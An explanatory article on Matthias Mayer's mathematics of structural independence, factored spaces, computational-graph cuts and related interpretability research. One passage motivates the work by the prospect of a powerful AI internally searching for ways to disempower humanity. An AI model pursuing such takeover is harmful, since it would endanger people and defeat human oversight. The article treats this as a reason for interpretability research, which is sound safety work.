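# Matthias G. Mayer on structure in computational systems, with the monotonicity argument about infra-Bayesian physicalism

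## Mayer's writings and the ideas they build on

Matthias G. Mayer is a mathematician who studies structural independence, meaning independence between quantities that follows from how a system works and holds whatever its exact probabilities are. The work began in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, and much of it appeared on the field's two linked forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It uses tools from probability theory and the mathematical study of cause and effect.

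### Publications

The earliest piece, *Trying to find the underlying structure of computational systems* (Mayer, 2022), dates from September 2022. In it, Mayer looked for a way to describe what a program or neural network does internally, beyond the outputs it produces. Mayer wrote it under the researcher John Wentworth in SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers.

By the following summer Mayer had moved to a more mathematical project. *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* (Mayer 2023) presents a bachelor's thesis from Kaiserslautern, *Causality with Deterministic Relationships*. The thesis restates a framework by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant in terms of functions and products, which Mayer considered more natural. It also proves that a computer can always decide in finite time what the framework allows one to infer, a question Garrabrant had left open.

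Garrabrant's framework covered only finite sets of possibilities. Mayer worked on the infinite case in the autumn of 2023, and LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page lists three posts: a counterexample on 2 October, a well-defined version of a central notion on 5 October, and the main theorem on 12 November. In a forum comment, Mayer gave reasons for studying the infinite case even though all data are finite. If a graph's points lie almost exactly on the diagonal, for example, one might want to infer that the two measured quantities are the same real number, and a real number has infinitely many possible values. Mayer added that the world is probably infinite in some respects, so one wants a theorem showing that enough data brings you close to the truth, much as the law of large numbers does for averages.

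Two papers followed in December 2024. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues (2024) proposed the framework as an alternative to causal graphs; the IT University of Copenhagen still listed the paper as a preprint in April 2026. Mayer alone wrote *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024), which extends the theory to very general random quantities. A version of it was Mayer's master's thesis at Bonn. Mayer revised the paper in June 2025 and posted it to LessWrong that July, and it was still the newest post on Mayer's forum page at the start of August 2026.

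According to LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page, David Matolcsi, not Mayer, wrote the April 2023 post "Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle, and I think this is a problem". The post is about a decision theory in which an agent holds sets of probability distributions and plans for the worst one. Mayer's forum page has no posts on that subject.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

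Wentworth, who mentored Mayer in 2022, is best known for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds will learn similar high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. An abstraction here is a summary that discards most of the information about a system and keeps what is needed to make predictions. For example, an engineer can ignore the individual electrons in a computer chip and track voltages, then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as an idealised logic circuit, and still predict nearly everything of interest.

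In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) set out a two-part case for the natural abstraction hypothesis. First, most ways of discarding information are useless, so a mind that needs to predict anything has few good options. Second, most minds need to predict roughly the same things, because distant parts of the world affect one another only through a few stable quantities. A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to track the motion of each hair on the cat, because noise hides those effects before they reach the mouse. The cat's position and direction do matter to the mouse, and would also matter to an animal with quite different goals.

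Different minds may still learn different concepts. One observer of a spinning gear might track its speed and another its temperature. Under the hypothesis, both choose from the same small set of concepts, which does not include the thermal motion of one particular atom. Wentworth also holds that this set is roughly discrete. Otherwise one mind could track speed, another speed plus a little temperature, and a third speed plus slightly more temperature, and there would be no sharp concepts.

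If this were true, it would matter a lot for AI. Researchers can read every number inside a neural network, but they mostly have to work out what the numbers represent. If the network's concepts largely coincide with human ones, researchers have something definite to look for. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* page, part of a survey of AI safety research, describes two uses. One is to inspect a system's safety properties in terms of the concepts it actually uses. The other is to "retarget its search", which means finding the component that works as the system's goal and replacing it with the user's values, expressed in concepts the system already has. The survey lists an estimated one to ten full-time-equivalent people working on the agenda and includes the joint paper on factored space models among the results.

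The evidence up to 2023 was mixed. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that people often pick up a concept from one or two examples, which would be strange if there were countless equally good candidates. They also note that AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, acquired concepts that human players use. But they cite experiments by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in which networks learned different internal representations of the same mathematical task, and learned them in different orders, even with the same architecture, data and data order. This counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, since one would most expect near-identical networks to agree, but it counts less against a version about everyday things like cats and gears, because the tasks were small and artificial.

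A more theoretical objection in the review bears directly on Mayer's later work. Wentworth's mathematics treats a natural abstraction as redundant information, meaning that many separate variables share it and one could lose any few of them and still recover it. But whether information is redundant depends on which variables one starts from. For example, if a large cluster of particles is described by the particles' positions, its overall location is highly redundant, since almost any handful of particles will reveal it. If the same cluster is described by its centre of mass and each particle's displacement from that centre, only the centre of mass gives the overall location, which can't be recovered if that variable is lost.

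Wentworth replied in the comments that the world itself supplies a strongly preferred way of dividing it up, because physical influence is local. On this view, nobody would sensibly choose variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and the remaining freedom in how to describe each patch doesn't affect the result. The review's side responded with tentative scepticism, pointing out that physicists routinely use the centre of mass, which is not local. So "reasonable" has to mean something narrower than what physicists find reasonable, and nobody had said what. Wentworth's reply seems stronger for cats and gears than for the inside of a neural network, where physical layout gives little guidance on whether single neurons or combinations of them are the right variables.

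### Independence and causal graphs

The question of where variables come from also arises in the theory of causation, and Mayer's later work approaches it from there. That theory rests on independence. Two variables X and Y are independent if learning one tells nothing about the other. In symbols, for all values x and y,

P(X = x and Y = y) = P(X = x) × P(Y = y).

Variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if, once Z is known, learning X gives no further information about Y. The formula is the same as for independence, with every probability conditional on the value of Z.

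A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and one that lands heads with probability 0.1. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it twice. Each toss has a 0.5 probability of heads, so if the tosses were independent, the probability of two heads would be 0.25. It is actually ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41. The tosses are dependent because a first head is evidence that the coin is the heads-heavy one, which raises the probability of a second head from 0.5 to 0.82. But they are conditionally independent given the coin, because for someone who knows which coin was drawn, the first toss gives no further information about the second. If it was the heads-heavy coin, for example, the second toss has a 0.9 probability of heads whatever the first result was.

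A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. In the bag example, an arrow runs from the coin to each toss. The Markov condition connects the graph to probabilities. Under this condition, once a variable's direct causes are known, the variable is independent of everything that is not downstream of it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed d-separation, a rule for finding which independences a causal graph's structure guarantees. Two small graphs illustrate most of the rule.

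The first is a chain, X → Z → Y. A sender transmits a random bit X, with 0 and 1 equally likely. A relay receives it as Z and passes Z on to a receiver, who gets Y. Each transmission is correct nine times in ten. Y matches X with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so X and Y are dependent. Knowing the middle variable, Z, blocks the chain, which means X then gives no further information about Y, because the only route from sender to receiver goes through the relay.

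If we match Z to the coin and X and Y to the two tosses, each combination of values has exactly the same probability in both examples. So no amount of data on these three variables could show whether Z is an intermediate step between X and Y or the common cause of both.

A collider, X → Z ← Y, behaves in the opposite way, because learning about the common effect Z can make the independent causes X and Y dependent. Suppose X and Y are independent tosses of a fair coin, and a bell Z rings if at least one lands heads. If you hear the bell, the probability that X is heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, since three of the four equally likely outcomes ring the bell and X is heads in two of those. If you then learn that Y was tails, X must be heads. If you instead learn that Y was heads, the probability that X is heads falls back to 1/2.

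The general rule applies these cases to every path between X and Y, where a path may follow arrows in either direction. A path is blocked if it passes through a known variable that is not a collider on that path, or through a collider when neither it nor anything downstream of it is known. If every path is blocked, the graph d-separates X from Y, and they are conditionally independent in every probability distribution that satisfies the Markov condition. If some path stays open, they are conditionally dependent in at least one such distribution, so the graph does not guarantee their independence.

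Pearl's methods can also work backwards, from data to causes. Chains and common causes produce the same independences in the data, but colliders produce different ones, so finding colliders often reveals the direction of some arrows. This requires assuming faithfulness, which means that the data show no independences beyond those the graph guarantees.

Faithfulness fails when one variable exactly determines another. For example, a graph might include the outdoor temperature in Celsius, the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and a household's heating bill. Once either temperature is known, the other adds no information about the bill. But no set of known variables can d-separate two nodes joined by an arrow, so a faithful graph could have no arrow between the bill and either temperature. The graph would then imply that the bill is independent of the temperature, which is false.

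Deleting the Fahrenheit column doesn't help anyone interested in abstraction, because an abstraction is usually an exact function of the details beneath it. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an image, where the raw data are pixels and the variables one cares about are the positions of objects, which may be functions of the pixels. They state that when such deterministic relationships are present, generally no causal graph satisfies both the Markov condition and faithfulness.

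### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's 2021 proposal, *Finite Factored Sets*, replaces the graph with a product. Garrabrant objected that Pearl's approach requires someone to choose the variables before the inference starts, and they may choose the wrong ones. Garrabrant instead starts from a set of possible outcomes and considers every variable that can be defined on it. A factored set is such a set together with a way of writing it as a product of background variables, called factors, so that choosing one value for each factor picks out exactly one outcome. Two coin tosses, for instance, have four outcomes. The factors could be the first toss and the second toss, or the first toss and whether the tosses match, since either pair fixes the outcome. Probabilities help to choose between the pairs, because the factors have to be independent. Suppose the first coin favours heads, and the second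 "toss" is a copy of the first that goes wrong one time in ten, at random. Then the two tosses are dependent, while the first toss and the match are independent, so only the second pair can serve as factors. Every other variable is a function of the factors, so exact relationships between variables cause no trouble. In slides for a 2021 talk, Garrabrant matched the new concepts to Pearl's, with the factored set in place of the graph and "conditional orthogonality" in place of d-separation. Mayer's bachelor's thesis calls the product a factor space, and the joint paper calls it a factored space.

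## Describing what a computation does internally

To ask which variables inside a program are independent, one first needs a way to write down what the program does. In the 2022 post, Mayer wanted a notation for this that would suit brains, computers and neural networks. It should let one recognise modules (parts that work largely on their own), search processes (parts that generate options and compare them) and "steering mechanisms". The post doesn't define a steering mechanism, and Mayer didn't reply when a commenter, Jalex S, asked whether it meant something like the outer loop of an optimisation algorithm. From how the post uses the term, it seems to be whatever part of a system sets the direction for later computations.

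### Behaviour and internals

Two programs can give the same output for every input and still work differently. Mayer gave two examples, sorting and path-finding, in reply to a commenter called Ilio. Some sorting algorithms repeatedly pick out the smallest number left in a list, while others split the list in half, sort each half and merge the results. Both methods produce the same sorted list. In path-finding, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route on a map by working outwards from the start, always continuing from the nearest place it has not yet processed, while a cruder program checks every possible route and picks the shortest.

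Mayer cares about the difference because it matters for prediction. Watching a system's behaviour shows only what it has done so far, which may not carry over to new inputs. A complete table of inputs and outputs would cover new inputs, but nobody has one for a neural network, and the main way to fill in another row is to run the network. Mayer would rather not do that with a very powerful AI. If researchers could locate search processes inside it, they could check, without running it, whether it searches for ways to disempower humanity.

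Another commenter, hold_my_fish, doubted that there is one true framework. Many quite different formalisms are Turing complete, meaning they can compute anything a computer can. Mathematics also has more than one foundation, since most teaching uses set theory and some proof-checking software uses type theory. Mayer replied that Turing completeness concerns only functional behaviour, whereas the aim was to express the actual computation.

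That deals with Turing completeness, but a version of the objection remains. Mayer wants equivalent descriptions of a neural network and of a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) that simulates it. The machine performs many steps that the network does not. The framework therefore has to ignore those steps, but not the steps that distinguish two sorting algorithms. Mayer gives no rule for telling the two cases apart.

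A forum post with similar aims, *Research agenda*, offers part of such a rule. It models a computation as a set of memory states plus a function that takes each state to the next. An abstraction keeps only some of the information in the state, and that information must determine what the abstraction keeps one step later. For a counter that goes up by one at each step, the last digit is a valid abstraction because a 4 always becomes a 5 and a 9 always becomes a 0. The first digit is not, because a 1 can stay a 1, as when 150 goes to 151, or become a 2, as when 199 goes to 200.

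This condition is too weak by itself, because keeping the whole state satisfies it, and so does keeping nothing. The proposed remedy is to look for small abstractions that also help predict something of interest. The condition also matches steps one to one, but the Turing machine needs many steps for each step of the network.

### Computational graphs and branching

Mayer's first candidate for the notation was the computational graph, a diagram in which nodes are intermediate values and arrows show which values are used to compute others. Each node applies a function, such as addition, to the values on its incoming arrows and passes the result along every outgoing arrow. Mayer describes this as essentially the same as a causal graph.

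Someone has to choose the graph's nodes. Adding two numbers can be a single node, or many if the graph tracks every binary digit. Choosing a single node means assuming that nothing of interest happens inside the addition. Mayer found this plausible because a module is unlikely to begin halfway through a sum, but it is the sort of prior choice that Garrabrant objected to in causal graphs.

A harder problem is that some programs perform different operations depending on their inputs. Mayer's example takes three inputs, a, b and c, and returns b + c if a is true and b − c otherwise. With a = 1 (true), b = 5 and c = 2, the program checks a, adds 5 and 2, and returns 7 without ever subtracting. In a graph with arithmetic nodes, the value of a would have to determine whether the last node is a plus or a minus. The result of one step would then change the graph itself, not just a value passing through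 it.

A commenter called rvnnt suggested a formula that keeps the graph fixed:

a × (b + c) + (1 − a) × (b − c).

With the same inputs, this gives 1 × 7 + 0 × 3 = 7. The answer is right, but the formula computes both 7 and 3 and then multiplies the 3 by zero. Mayer replied that the program does not do this. Anyone who read the formula's graph as an account of the program would wrongly conclude that the program had computed b − c. For other programs, a formula of rvnnt's kind would fail where the program does not. "If c is zero return 0, otherwise return b / c" runs safely when c is zero, but the formula would have to divide by zero.

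The same commenter also suggested currying, which turns a function of several inputs into one that takes the first input and returns a function of the rest. Here, one node would receive a and output the addition function if a is 1 or the subtraction function if a is 0. The next node would apply that function to 5 and 2. When a is 1, no node computes the unused 3, and the graph stays fixed. Mayer liked the idea but thought that it fails, or becomes very unnatural, once the two branches contain different numbers of nodes with different connections. Suppose one branch sorts a list in fifty steps and the other returns it unchanged. If the sorting branch is selected, the value passed along the arrow would be an entire fifty-node graph, and the structure Mayer wanted to see would be inside that value.

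Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, didn't see the difficulty, since non-linear operations in a neural network can implement the equivalent of an "if". Mayer didn't reply to that comment and left the problem unsolved, on the grounds that a neural network's graph stays the same whatever the input.

That is no longer a safe assumption. In a mixture-of-experts language model, a component called a router sends each piece of text to a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts, and the others don't run. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A fixed graph of the model would have to include every expert and multiply most of their outputs by zero, as rvnnt's formula does with the 3.

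### Cuts

Partway through a program's run, later steps will use only some of the values computed so far. Mayer calls the values still to be used the computational state. A complete cut is the set of all the nodes that hold them, and an incomplete cut contains only some of those nodes. Mayer also gives a test that doesn't refer to time. A cut is complete if every path from an input to the output crosses it, and incomplete otherwise. Anyone who knows all the values in a complete cut can work out the output without going back to the inputs.

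A small network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, followed by a layer of two neurons, h₁ and h₂, a second layer, g₁ and g₂, and an output, y. In this network, each node has an arrow to every node in the next layer.

| Cut | Complete? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ (one neuron) | No | The path x₁ → h₂ → g₁ → y avoids it |
| h₁, h₂ (a layer) | Yes | Every path goes through h₁ or h₂ |
| h₁, g₁ (spans two layers) | No | The path x₁ → h₂ → g₂ → y avoids it |
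| h₁, h₂, g₁ (spans two layers) | Yes | This is the state after the network has computed g₁ but not g₂ |

A fully connected network has few cuts, so Mayer suggested pruning connections that make little difference. For example, if the connection from h₁ to g₂ has a weight of zero, no remaining step uses h₁ once g₁ is computed, so h₂ and g₁ form a complete cut across two layers.

The values in a cut form a vector. If h₂ is 3 and g₁ is 4, the vector is (3, 4). Mayer calls the space of these vectors Cut Activation Space. A neuron is a cut with one node, and a layer is a cut with all the nodes in one row, so the space covers both of the things that researchers usually look at in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

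Researchers often treat a feature, something the network represents such as a dog's ear, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. They measure how active the feature is by projection, which is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. Along the first axis, (3, 4) and (3, 40) both score 3. Mayer wasn't convinced that projection is the right measure and wondered about penalising the part of the vector that lies off the direction, which would give (3, 40) a lower score than (3, 4).

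A recent experiment strengthens that doubt. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Going further along a direction can therefore do something other than add more of the same feature. Hewitt found the vector by optimisation, so the experiment shows how the model responds when the vector is added, but not whether the model uses such directions without intervention. Hewitt sees no good reason to regard the vectors researchers normally use as more natural.

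Ilio raised a different difficulty, asking how the approach would handle embodied cognition and external memory, but Mayer did not answer. If someone does long division on paper, the figures on the paper belong to the state by the definition above, because later steps use them. A complete cut therefore has to include both the paper and the person. This is consistent, but it makes the system's boundary depend on where the analyst stops drawing the graph.

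### The proposed test

Mayer suggested trying the idea on a convolutional network, a standard type of image network. Researchers already use feature visualisation on these networks, adjusting an image until a chosen neuron or direction responds as strongly as possible and then looking at what the image shows. Mayer proposed doing the same for directions in a cut that is neither a neuron nor a layer. Recognisable features there would suggest that such cuts are worth studying. If meaningful features appeared only in layers, Mayer thought there should be a reason for it in the graph.

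The post also contains a candidate for that reason. Whatever order a network does its calculations in, a whole layer has to be in the state at some point, because the next layer needs all of it. In the small network, h₁ and h₂ are in the state together under any order, but g₁ joins them only if the program computes g₁ before g₂. On this argument, layers are the natural cuts, and the mixed cuts seem to arise only from the order the program happens to use.

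But the argument for layers depends on dense connections, so it is weak for convolutional networks, which are where Mayer proposed to look. In a convolutional network, a node typically takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. A program could therefore process one corner of the image through several layers before starting on the next corner, without holding a whole early layer at once.

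The post reports no attempt at the test. Mayer would ideally like an algorithm that finds the meaningful cuts and the meaningful directions in them, but he thought this was a very hard problem. Jalex S asked how complex a computation would have to be before a cut revealed something hard to find in a layer, and got no answer.

### Neurons, layers or several layers

Later interpretability research did not set out to test cuts, but some of it bears on where meaningful features are.

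Single neurons look more promising for describing a network's computation than they did in 2022. Many researchers had given up on them because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames this mostly on flawed architectures and weak tools. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1 had been interpretable. After ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data, Cammarata judged 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

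However, a legible neuron may still be too small a unit for describing what a model does. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 models and counted the neurons each had to keep. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the count rose from about 14,000 per token (a word or part of one) in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Nobody could follow a computation involving that many neurons without grouping them somehow, which is roughly the problem of finding meaningful cuts.

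Some researchers look for features that span layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for parts of a language model. Each feature in the replacement reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. With this replacement, they drew computational graphs of how the model answers particular prompts, but warned that it might use different mechanisms from the original.

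*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that this can happen. The researchers built a tiny network by hand that first checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and whether exactly one of c and d is true, then checks whether both conditions hold. The trained replacement gave the right output for all sixteen inputs but skipped the second step, and its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly. Training had rewarded it for using few active features, and having an active feature write to one more layer barely reduced that reward. Mayer's complaint about rvnnt's formula also applies here, because the output is correct but the account of the steps is wrong.

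Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured how many layers a feature depends on. They used crosscoders, which learn one set of features from several layers at once, in this case eight. They blanked out each layer in turn and recorded how much the feature's activation changed. The feature's score is the sum of these changes divided by the largest one. If blanking one layer changes a feature by 60%, blanking either of two others changes it by 30%, and blanking any of the rest has no effect, the score is 120/60 = 2. Features from standard crosscoders averaged about 2 out of a possible 8.

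A modified training method roughly doubled the average. With it, a feature for US states and cities scored 6.9 and one for negative emotional words scored 7.0, while features for digits and closing brackets scored 1.0. This is some evidence that concepts involve more layers than surface patterns do. But the modified method blanks out layers at random during training, which pushes features to spread across layers.

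A high score also has two possible explanations, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes. Several layers may form a feature jointly, or one layer may form it and later layers may pass it on, since each layer of these models adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Only joint formation would give much reason to look at cuts across layers. If layer five forms a feature that survives unchanged to layer twelve, the feature can score highly even though it could be found from any one of those layers alone.

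## Independence that follows from structure

When one layer of a network forms a feature and later layers copy it, the feature and its copies are variables that determine one another exactly. Causal graphs work poorly with such variables. Garrabrant and colleagues consider causal graphs powerful when researchers know the relevant variables and all of them are at the same level of abstraction. They proposed factored spaces for the other cases.

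### Where causal graphs fail

Let A be the temperature in Celsius, B the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and C a shop's ice-cream sales. As with the heating bill earlier, A and C are independent given B, and B and C are independent given A. A faithful graph would therefore have no arrow between C and either temperature, which would wrongly make sales independent of the temperature.

Adding an arrow from A to C doesn't help, because the graph then no longer guarantees that A and C are independent given B. Adding a fourth node for the weather, with arrows to A, B and C, doesn't help either. The path from A through the weather to C stays open when only B is known, so the graph again fails to guarantee that independence.

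Garrabrant and colleagues use a mean to show the same conflict between a system's details and a summary of them. Suppose a building has a hundred thermometers, and its boiler responds only to their average reading. The average adds no information about the boiler if we already know all hundred readings, and the individual readings add none if we already know the average. A faithful graph therefore can't connect the boiler to the average or to any thermometer, although the boiler depends on them.

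### Factors and histories

A factored space is a product Ω = Ω₁ × Ω₂ × … × Ωₙ, and the factor Uᵢ gives the i-th value of an outcome. X and Y are structurally independent if they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another.

Nobody can check every choice of probabilities one by one, so the theory uses histories. The history of X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values determine X. For example, if U₁ and U₂ are independent bits and Z = U₁ XOR U₂, which is 1 exactly when the bits differ, then H(U₁) = {1}, H(U₂) = {2} and H(Z) = {1, 2}. Two variables are structurally independent exactly when their histories share no factor, so U₁ and U₂ are structurally independent, but U₁ and Z are not.

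U₁ and Z can still be independent by coincidence. Let q be the probability that U₂ is 1. Then Z is 1 with probability q if U₁ is 0, and with probability 1 − q if U₁ is 1. When U₂ is fair, both probabilities are 0.5, so learning U₁ doesn't change the probability that Z is 1. When q is 0.7, they are 0.7 and 0.3, so U₁ and Z are no longer independent. Bias in U₁ makes no difference. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that a coin with a 51% chance of heads would break an independence of this kind, but that is true only if that coin is in U₂'s position.

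Once something else is known, histories need an extra condition. The history of X given Z = z is the smallest set of factors J that meets two requirements:

- Among the outcomes where Z = z, the factors in J fix X.
- Among those outcomes, every combination of values that the factors in J can take occurs with every combination that the remaining factors can take.

The second requirement is the rectangle condition. If you plot the values of J on one axis and the values of the remaining factors on the other, the possible outcomes must form a grid with no gaps.

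The XOR example shows why the theory needs the rectangle condition. If Z = 0, the only possible outcomes are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so either factor alone fixes U₁ and there is no single smallest set. Without the condition, one could give U₁ the history {1} and U₂ the history {2} and conclude that they are independent, even though they are always equal. The condition rules out both histories because each bit can still be 0 or 1, but (0, 1) and (1, 0) are impossible. Given Z = 0, U₁ and U₂ therefore both have the history {1, 2}. Because their histories overlap, the two bits are not structurally independent given Z.

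In the temperature example, the first factor is the temperature and the second is everything else that affects ice-cream sales. A and B both have the history {1}, and C has the history {1, 2}. All three share the first factor, so no two are structurally independent. If A is 30°C, the first factor has one value and the second can take any value, so the remaining set is a rectangle. B has to be 86°F, so no factor is needed to fix it and its history is empty. The history of C is now {2}. These two histories don't overlap, so B and C are independent given A, and the same argument works with A and B swapped. The factored space represents both the dependence and the conditional independences, which no graph could combine.

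### The fundamental theorem

The fundamental theorem for finite factored spaces states that X and Y are structurally independent given Z exactly when, for every value z that Z can take, the histories of X and Y given Z = z have no factor in common. Garrabrant proved this for finite factored sets.

Independence follows fairly easily from separate histories. Let J be the history of X given Z = z. By the rectangle condition, the factors in J remain independent of all the others once Z = z is known. X is then a function of the factors in J, and Y is a function of some of the others, so X and Y are independent given Z = z.

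The other direction is harder. One has to show that if X and Y are independent for every choice of factor probabilities, their histories can't overlap. Independence given Z = z means that, for all x and y,

P(X = x, Y = y, Z = z) × P(Z = z) = P(X = x, Z = z) × P(Y = y, Z = z).

Each of these probabilities is a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors' values. In the XOR example, if a₀ and a₁ are the probabilities that U₁ is 0 or 1, and b₀ and b₁ are the same for U₂, then P(Z = 0) = a₀b₀ + a₁b₁. If the equation holds for every choice of probabilities, the two sides must be the same polynomial. A polynomial can be written as a product of indivisible polynomials in only one way, like a whole number as a product of primes.

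Every term of P(Z = z) contains exactly one probability from each factor, so its indivisible pieces involve separate groups of factors. Each piece must divide P(X = x, Z = z) for every x, or P(Y = y, Z = z) for every y. If a piece failed to divide the first for some x and the second for some y, it would divide the left side of the equation but not the right. If a piece divides all the polynomials for X, its group of factors has no bearing on X once Z = z is known, so the group is not in X's history. The same holds for Y, so no group can be in both histories. In the XOR example, a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ is indivisible, so the two bits form a single group.

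The theorem covers d-separation as a special case. To turn a causal graph into a factored space, one can give each node a factor that lists the node's value for every combination of its direct causes' values. The earlier relay example, X → Z → Y, allows three simpler factors: the original bit, whether the first transmission fails, and whether the second does. If Z = 0, either the sender sent 0 and the first transmission worked, or the sender sent 1 and it failed. Once Z is known, each of the first two factors therefore determines the other, but the third is unrestricted. Given Z, the history of X is {1, 2} and the history of Y is {3}, so X and Y are independent, as d-separation also implies.

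Mayer's bachelor's thesis, as summarised in *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, proves that the two methods always agree on a graph's own nodes. The thesis also defines interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside, and shows that they give the same probabilities as interventions in a causal graph.

Variables that aren't nodes in the causal graph also have histories. In the relay example, whether X and Y agree depends only on the two transmission errors, so this variable has history {2, 3} and is structurally independent of X. If one added it to the graph as a common effect of X and Y, d-separation would not reveal this independence.

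In a factored space built from a graph, the history of a node's ancestor is part of the node's own history. Section 3 of Mayer's 2024 paper uses "ancestor" the wrong way round, and Definition 3.3 has an X where there should be a Y. Both are correct in the joint paper.

### Infinite spaces

Garrabrant described variables as partitions, which sort the outcomes into groups. For two coin tosses, the number of heads is a partition into three groups. Mayer's thesis treats variables as functions, so the number of heads is a function with the values 0, 1 and 2. The two descriptions are equivalent when there are finitely many outcomes. Functions help with the infinite case because probability theory already treats random quantities that way.

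The thesis covered infinite spaces only for independence without conditioning. While extending it, Mayer wrote in a comment that the work was almost finished except for conditional independence on uncountable sets, such as the real numbers. The 2024 paper covers that case.

A variable's history can depend on what is known. Suppose U₁ and U₂ are independent bits and U₃ is a random real number between 0 and 1. If U₃ is above ½, X = U₁ and Y = U₂, and otherwise X = U₂ and Y = U₁. Given U₃, X and Y are independent, because they always come from different bits. The history of X is {1} when U₃ is above ½ and {2} otherwise, and for Y it's the other way round. If each variable had to have one fixed history, both histories would be {1, 2}, and the theory would wrongly imply that X and Y are dependent.

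In a finite space, one can find the history separately for each possible value of the known variable. That doesn't work here because any exact value of U₃, such as 0.3, has probability zero. The usual formula for the probability that X = 1 given U₃ = 0.3 would divide zero by zero. Probability theory instead defines the conditional probabilities for all values of U₃ together. But one can change them at any set of values whose total probability is zero and still satisfy the definition, so no single value has a definite history.

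Mayer therefore defines the history as a random set of indices, which assigns a set of factors to each outcome. Two random sets count as the same if they differ only with probability zero. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if their random histories share a factor with probability zero.

The general theorem is also restricted to probability distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to the original one, meaning that every event with probability zero in the original has probability zero in them too. Without this condition, one could choose a distribution in which U₃ is always 0.3, and the answer would depend on the one value that the definition leaves open.

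### Inferring which variable comes first

Structural independence can sometimes show the direction of causation between two variables. In the earlier example, V₁ is a coin toss and V₂ is a copy that is wrong one time in ten. Here, V₁ is heads (1) with probability 0.8. The variable Z = V₁ XOR V₂ is 1 when the copy is wrong.

| V₁ | V₂ | Z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
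| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

As before, V₁ and V₂ are dependent, while V₁ and Z are independent. In a causal graph of V₁ and V₂ alone, the arrow could point in either direction. V₂ and Z are dependent, since the copy is wrong about 3% of the time when V₂ is 1 and 31% when V₂ is 0.

Now assume that the independence of V₁ and Z is structural, so their histories have no factor in common. V₂ and Z together fix V₁, so every factor in V₁'s history must be in V₂'s history or Z's. None is in Z's history, so all of them are in V₂'s. V₂ also depends on the factors in Z's history, so its history is strictly larger than V₁'s. In this framework, that means V₁ comes before V₂.

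Mayer's Section 9 restates this example, originally Garrabrant's, in terms of structural causal models. These are causal graphs with an equation that sets each variable from its direct causes and independent background variables. Mayer stated the result in a comment: if such a model makes V₁ and Z structurally independent, V₁ is an ancestor of V₂ in its graph. Mayer's discussion of a similar example implies that adding a hidden variable W, with V₁ an exact copy of W and V₂ a noisy one, leaves the graph essentially the same, because W and V₁ carry the same information.

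### From data to structure

The table alone doesn't prove that V₁ came first. A program could choose V₂ first, making it 1 with probability 0.74. It could then set V₁ to 1 with probability 0.973 if V₂ is 1, or 0.308 if V₂ is 0. This would reproduce the table, up to rounding. But if 0.308 were changed to 0.5, Z would be 1 about 15.3% of the time when V₁ is 1 and 13.3% when V₁ is 0, so V₁ and Z would no longer be independent. If V₁ comes first, V₁ and Z stay independent even if the coin's bias or the copying error rate changes.

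So inferring the order requires assuming that an observed independence is structural and not a coincidence of the factor probabilities. Mayer's thesis uses the fundamental theorem to justify this assumption, and the theorem gives it some support. When an independence isn't structural, only a thin set of factor probabilities produces it, much as a line is a thin part of a square. If the probabilities were drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of their falling in that set would be zero.

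However, people sometimes choose the numbers on purpose. In a one-time pad, a method of encryption, the sender combines each message bit M with a secret key bit K to get the encrypted bit E = M XOR K. M is independent of K, and because the key is exactly fair, M is also independent of E. If both independences were structural, M's history would share no factors with K's history or E's history. But K and E together fix M, so M's history would have to be empty and the message could never vary. No factored space can represent all the independences in this system as structural, so the assumption is false here.

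Measured data add another problem, because they can only show approximate independence. If U₂ in the earlier XOR example has a 51% chance of being 1, then Z is 1 with probability 0.51 or 0.49, depending on U₁. With a fair U₁, it takes about 10,000 observations before that gap is twice its standard error, and a much smaller sample would usually look consistent with independence. Considering every possible variable makes mistakes more likely. Ten outcomes can be grouped in 115,975 ways, which gives about 6.7 billion pairs of variables to compare, and some will look independent by chance.

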